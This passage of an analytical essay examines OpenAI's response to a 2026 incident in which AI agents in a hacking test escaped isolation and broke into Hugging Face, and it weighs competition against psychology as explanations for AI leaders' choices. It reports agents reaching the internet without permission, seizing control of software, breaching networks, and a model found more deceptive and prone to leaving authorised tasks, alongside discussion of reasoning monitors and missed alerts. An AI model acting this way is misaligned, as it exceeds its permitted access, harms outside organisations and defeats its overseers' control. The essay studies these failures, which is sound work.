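The employees' concern also proved accurate. OpenAI already used software on many training runs to monitor models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on the tests that led to the breach. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. The estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI has since improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident.

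Rejecting the warning may have been reasonable even though it proved accurate. Executives at a large AI company probably receive many warnings, and nobody outside the company knows how many similar ones were false alarms. It is also unclear whether the two employees had this hacking test in mind. Such tests are meant to show how dangerous a model is, so slowing them down can delay the discovery of a danger.

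OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, denied that the company neglects warnings, saying that it takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the New York Times article. Employees told the newspaper that Greg Brockman and the chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily decisions about security and that Sam Altman was not deeply involved, but this does not establish who answered the e-mails.

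On the public evidence, the reply probably showed impaired judgement, because extending software OpenAI already owned to cover a risky test should have been a small burden compared with the harm from a serious breach. This conclusion would be weaker if records showed that executives had checked the monitoring and had good reason to think it sufficient.

### Were the earlier incidents near misses?

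In May a safeguard clearly failed, because agents reached the internet when they should have had no access. In June agents that should have been isolated were communicating, and by 5 July they controlled software they were only supposed to use. All three events were therefore near misses rather than false alarms.

However, the alert on 27 June could easily have looked like a false alarm. The test requires models to hack, so a security alert about hacking during the test may seem to reflect normal work. The on-call staff had a ready explanation for the alert, and it was partly correct, but it left out the fact that the agents were acting outside the test.

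Whether the on-call staff should have stopped the test depends on how often such alerts precede a breach and how much stopping costs. If one alert in 100 precedes a $200 million breach that stopping the test would prevent, each alert carries an expected loss of $2 million, and stopping is worthwhile if it costs less than that. Delaying one test by a few days may well cost less. But OpenAI has published neither the share of alerts that precede a breach nor the cost of stopping a test, and the on-call staff may have had no guidance on how to weigh them.

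These staff were not leaders, so their decision is weak evidence about how powerful people reason. It is better evidence about the organisation, which left an important choice to people who did not know what the team in May had seen.

The response to the outage fits poorly with the theory that people treat near misses as harmless. Responders opened a security incident, shut the software down and fixed it before allowing tests to resume. But they drew too narrow a lesson. They closed the weaknesses they had found, but the models could still find others and still tended to look for them. Agents were back on the internet within a day of the restart.

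Normalisation of deviance does not fit well either. NASA managers repeatedly and formally accepted damaged seals over several years. At OpenAI, only about six weeks passed between the sighting in May and the restart in July, and no known document shows anyone accepting unauthorised internet access as normal.

OpenAI reacted differently to another model at around the same time. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the company stopped staff from using a long-running research model that had taken unwanted actions, studied the failures, wrote new tests and then restored limited access. All this had happened by 22 July, so the pause almost certainly began before OpenAI knew about its role in the Hugging Face breach. In its account, OpenAI stressed the need to be able to pause or roll back a model.

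OpenAI could therefore recognise a warning and act on it without a disaster forcing it to. One difference from the hacking test is that OpenAI was monitoring the long-running model closely. Unwanted behaviour may also stand out more in ordinary research than in a hacking test.

### Deadlines, tiredness and weak oversight

There is little direct evidence of deadline pressure apart from the executives' reply. No public record shows that anyone restarted the tests early to meet a release date, though restarting them three days after the outage looks hasty now. A research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release carried out most of the attack, although the tests also included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release.

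The record also does not show whether anyone was stressed or short of sleep. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on weekends, and 5 July was during the American Independence Day holiday. Fewer senior people may have been available to give advice, but OpenAI has not published its staffing on those days.

The evidence on oversight is thin for the period before the breach and much better afterwards. OpenAI says that it regularly briefed the Safety and Security Committee of its nonprofit's board once the investigation had begun. There is no public evidence that the committee heard about the employees' e-mails, the sighting in May or the outage. If it did not, its members lacked the information they needed to use their power to object.

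Regulators had even less chance to intervene. As The Next Web explains, European law requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report serious incidents, but the duty begins when a model goes on the market, and the prototype never did. A company can therefore run its riskiest experiments on a model the duty does not cover.

OpenAI's danger levels were also hard for outsiders to interpret. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the company rated GPT-5.6 "High" for cybersecurity risk, the lower of the two levels in its safety framework. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, argued that if a model could escape and attack another company without reaching the "Critical" level, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Because people could still argue about the threshold after the breach, it is unlikely to have helped on-call staff decide when to stop a test.

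Meta and Anthropic said that their models had also broken into real organisations during tests, and blamed a contractor that had wrongly given the models internet access. These similar failures make it less likely that the personalities of OpenAI's leaders were the only cause.

### What leaders did after the breach

OpenAI acted much more cautiously once it knew what had happened. It blocked the hacking test on 20 July, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. It then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards models for success, on the latest models it intended to release. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold, and the company said the delays had been costly.

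In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) quoted Saachi Jain's explanation that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. In November OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, the same month (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026).

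These decisions are consistent with the idea that judgement recovers once a danger is undeniable, since largely the same leaders accepted delays that they had apparently been unwilling to accept before. But the breach also gave them much stronger evidence of danger, and the resulting subpoenas and bad publicity gave them another reason to slow down. These changes would have made leaders more cautious even if they had reasoned well all along, or if they cared only about the company's reputation.

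OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence of a real improvement, because the company acted on test results before the model was known to have harmed anyone. In the spring, executives had put the release schedule first. But OpenAI made this decision only two months after the breach, while state officials were watching. A similar choice after a long quiet period would be more convincing.

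Some of OpenAI's other conduct since July has raised doubts. Independent security researchers told The New York Times that the company at first ignored their reports of flaws that exposed its internal messages. Forlini reported that in October the company dismissed two people who had worked on the breach investigation, and that they dispute its reasons.

Such a recovery would come too late to help in a developing crisis, when the danger can still be denied. OpenAI's most useful change may therefore be one that relies less on leaders' judgement. On 27 June the test went on because nobody had shown that it was dangerous. Thiokol's managers had likewise wanted proof of danger on the night before Challenger's launch. A new OpenAI rule for the most severe alerts reverses this burden of proof. Responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert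 is false.

Such a rule could have paused the tests about five hours earlier on 19 July. According to OpenAI's timeline, the alert came at 12.03 and the first steps to stop the tests came at 17.37. In between, agents broke much further into the company's own network. A pause after half an hour would probably have prevented most of that. But the rule applies only if a person or monitoring software first classes an alert as severe, and on 27 June the on-call staff did not think the activity was serious enough to stop the test.

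## Whether competition and incentives explain the decisions better than psychology

An AI company loses little by pausing a test for a few hours, but if it stopped work on its next model for a year, it could lose its lead, customers and best staff while its rivals carried on with much the same work. Leaders who refuse to stop may therefore understand the danger well, in which case calmer executives with braver boards would make the same decision.

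The argument for continuing runs as follows:

1. Rivals will build the technology anyway.
2. One company's halt barely lowers the total risk.
3. A careful company at the front makes the technology safer.
4. Therefore a careful company should continue.

A leader could accept all of this after reasoning calmly from good evidence. But each step is also convenient for anyone who owns shares in an AI company to believe, much as the belief that house prices would keep rising was convenient for the mortgage managers who bought homes before the crash.

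### Will rivals carry on anyway?

The AI race is close, which is the best reason to think competition and incentives will explain leaders' decisions better than psychology does. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to an extract in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

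However, what rivals do may depend on what they see others doing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 people for a mock AI race. In each round, players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Each unsafe choice raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their rival had just done so, and those who had fallen behind tended to choose it more than those ahead.

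The researchers found these patterns while exploring the data, after their planned predictions had failed. Players' taste for risk did not predict their choices, and raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference. The experiment supports the view that competition matters, but it doesn't show that people in a race calculate well, since someone weighing risks and benefits would normally be more careful at 90% than at 60%.

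If rivals copy restraint as well as recklessness, a leader who assumes that they will never stop racing helps to keep them racing. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants to test that assumption. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, then trying hard to negotiate a slowdown. Research would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless. A leader who feels certain that rivals would reject a deal, when nobody has offered them one, could be believing it because it is convenient.

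### Does one company's halt help?

Under the stopping rule, halting can be worthwhile for several companies together but not for one alone. Suppose two companies together create a 5% risk of a disaster that would cost each of them $2 billion, and halting costs a company $50 million. If one company halts alone, the risk falls to 4%, which reduces its expected loss by $20 million, less than the cost of halting. If both halt, the risk falls to 1%, perhaps because most of the danger came from rushing to beat each other. Each company's expected loss then falls by $80 million, which is more than the cost of halting.

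The table gives one company's expected cost in millions of dollars, including the cost of any halt.

| | Rival carries on | Rival halts |
|---|---|---|
| Company carries on | 100 | 80 |
| Company halts | 130 | 70 |

A company does better to match its rival, whether the rival carries on or halts. Two leaders who see the danger accurately could therefore both carry on, although both would be better off if they both halted. To halt, each needs only a good reason to trust that the other will halt too.

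If a company can profit by breaking an agreement, the agreement needs inspections and penalties as well as trust. If carrying on alone would win the company more than $10 million of its rival's business, it does better to carry on whether or not its rival stops. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a term that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied to the AI companies.

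The calculation changes again if other people bear most of the loss. Suppose the disaster would cost each company only $500 million but would cost the public $20 billion. A joint halt would save each company $20 million, which is less than halting would cost it, so neither would agree even if it fully trusted the other. The joint halt would save the public $800 million, and even a lone halt would save the public $200 million, four times what it would cost the company.

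Halting can be worthwhile even if it barely lowers the risk, because cutting the chance of a huge loss by one percentage point is a large benefit. A leader who counts only the company's losses may judge its interests correctly but ignores most of the known stakes. Better reasoning about the company's interests would not correct that omission, but a law that made the company pay for the public's losses might.

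### Does a careful leader make AI safer?

Amodei argues that a responsible company can start a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. He asks people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

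Amodei thinks a company can pull others towards safety with more force from the front, but he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race for more powerful AI as well as a race for safety. He adds that a company can set a good example from second place. Amodei accepts this, though he thinks the example has less force.

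Anthropic's presence at the front does harm if its speed raises the total risk by more than its example lowers it. Nobody has measured either effect, and the evidence that its example lowers risk comes mainly from Amodei, who has a lot to gain from believing it. Several chief executives may each think their own company is the most careful, in which case most of them are wrong.

Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Whether it stops therefore depends heavily on a single judgement, made by people who would lose a fortune if they changed their minds.

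### How a race can be dangerous without bad judgement

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI, in which nobody reasons badly. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

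A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains ε × s × e/μ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and on those occasions it now runs an extra risk of ε, so it loses ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

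s = μ / (e × n),

or at complete safety if μ is at least e × n.

When μ and the enmity e both equal 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. Halving the enmity lowers the chance of disaster to zero for two teams and to 60% for five.

More information can make the race more dangerous. In the example with two teams, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67% if the teams know how capable they are. When all the teams' capabilities are public, the leading team can be only as careful as its lead allows. This gives some support to the idea that a leader can be careful, but only if it is far ahead, and the American companies are only months apart.

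Psychology could still affect this race through e. Executives who exaggerate how bad a rival's victory would be will cut safety further than they should, and the equations don't distinguish exaggerated fear from justified fear.

Later models differ on whether greater danger makes racers stop. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025), the catastrophe would hurt all racers equally, so it cancels out when they compare deploying first with waiting, and a larger catastrophe would not deter them. This result depends on assuming that the rival will go ahead anyway and that coming second is worth almost nothing.

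*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that can watch each other and speed up or pause at any time. If the shared danger is low enough, both race. If it is high enough, racing without pause is no longer stable, because a firm gains by slowing down even when its rival doesn't. At levels in between, the firms may settle into racing or restraint, depending on what each expects of the other, as in the table above. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival notices.

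Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled how competition affects the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen for the labs' joint benefit, it takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is about 4%. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down, but not by as much.

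Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from an illustrative scenario, so they are not forecasts. The model also cannot show that competition explains the speed better than psychology does. Gan assumed how fast the labs race, then adjusted the incentive from the contest until the model matched that speed. Impatience and the labs' disregard for harm to one another provided less than a tenth of the incentive needed, so Gan attributed the rest to the contest. If real leaders race partly because they underestimate the danger, this method would count the effect of that mistake as an effect of competition.

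### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents whoever is in charge, even without bad judgement or competition. These systems are complex, so small failures combine in ways that nobody foresaw. They are also tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Adding safeguards may not help, because each one makes the system more complex.

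His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open while a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and colleagues at Berkeley replied that some organisations run complex, tightly coupled systems with very few accidents. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where staff train constantly and junior people can stop an operation. Scott Sagan (1993) examined the safety record of American nuclear weapons and found many alarming near misses, which he thought fitted Perrow's theory better.

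Andrew Hopkins, another sociologist, disputed the Three Mile Island case itself. Eighteen months before the accident, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators had made a similar mistake. An engineer at the company that made both reactors wanted to alert other plants, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island. If it had, the operators might have recognised the problem, so an ordinary failure to pass on bad news contributed a good deal to the accident.

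OpenAI described the Hugging Face breach as an outlier that needed several things to go wrong together, which resembles Perrow's theory. But staff had about seven weeks between the first sighting of the agents' message board and the breach, a long time for a tightly coupled system. The theory fits 19 July better, when agents broke much further into OpenAI's network within hours.

Perrow did not think his theory excused leaders. He concluded that societies should abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power, because no operator could make them safe enough. If advanced AI is similar, the decision to build it matters more than how well people manage it afterwards.

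### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

During 2026, people inside the AI companies said increasingly openly that competition was preventing them from slowing down. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", as The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* reports. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI's acceleration, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

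Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. He changed his mind because AI was speeding up AI research and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

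On 30 November Amodei outlined a law that would require companies to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and give evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The law would let the government block dangerous training or releases. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. But *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) points out that 11 weeks after Amodei's first essay there were no new laws.

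David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. He argued that big labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while firms that make many small custom models cannot. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) raises a different suspicion, calling the big companies' request for an exemption from competition law a ruse.

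A rule can reduce danger and protect large companies at the same time, so the charge does not show that Amodei is insincere. The charge is also more plausible for some of the proposals than for others. Compulsory testing would heavily burden small developers if the law covered small models. The waiting period would mainly slow the leading companies, because it applies to frontier models that are significantly more capable than earlier ones.

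### Evidence that could separate the explanations

One way to test the competition explanation is to compare leaders' private conduct with their public claims, because leaders trapped by competition should be as worried in private as in public. Many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI have described serious fears about unreleased models. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote publicly that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Simple denial of the danger therefore does not explain well why these companies carry on.

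In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the critic David Karpf observes that Amodei was very concerned, yet not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. This is weak evidence of insincerity, because a company that wants to keep competing needs the money.

Easy precautions are a better test of whether competition explains a company's decisions, because the company can take them without falling behind its rivals. Competition can explain why OpenAI would not stop for a year, but it is a much weaker explanation for why the company did not extend its existing monitoring software to its riskiest hacking test.

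Another test is how leaders behave when their incentives change. OpenAI became more cautious after the Hugging Face breach, but the breach changed the evidence it had as well as its incentives, so this case cannot settle the question. Government restrictions provide a clearer case. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks before the end of July to comply with export controls. In mid-September, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) still described Anthropic as winning the race. Anthropic evidently kept its lead despite losing several weeks of sales, although it might not have if it had halted research.

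Anthropic has also chosen to slow down a little. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and will try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

Lifland's modelling suggests that the six-week delay will put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The figure supports the claim that one company's restraint achieves little, but it also suggests that Anthropic gave up less than it seemed to.

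The most revealing test of whether competition and incentives explain the decisions better than psychology would be a real offer of coordination. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, Anthropic said in June that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI argued that same week that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules. Neither company had to give anything up by making its statement, because no system existed for checking such a slowdown. The White House accord that six companies signed in September is not a test either, because it puts no limit on speed, as Gan notes.

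A government could help distinguish between these explanations by proposing a specific limit with a start date, inspections and penalties. Leaders whose only obstacle is competition would be expected to accept it, while those who raise a new objection whenever someone answers the last one are probably rationalising. Lobbying in private against limits they had requested in public would point to cynicism. Refusing a limit that left out China would be harder to interpret, because a leader could reasonably fear losing to Chinese companies.

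The explanations can also both be true. If Bénabou's model of collective denial is right, an executive who feels unable to stop the race has a strong motive to believe it will end well.
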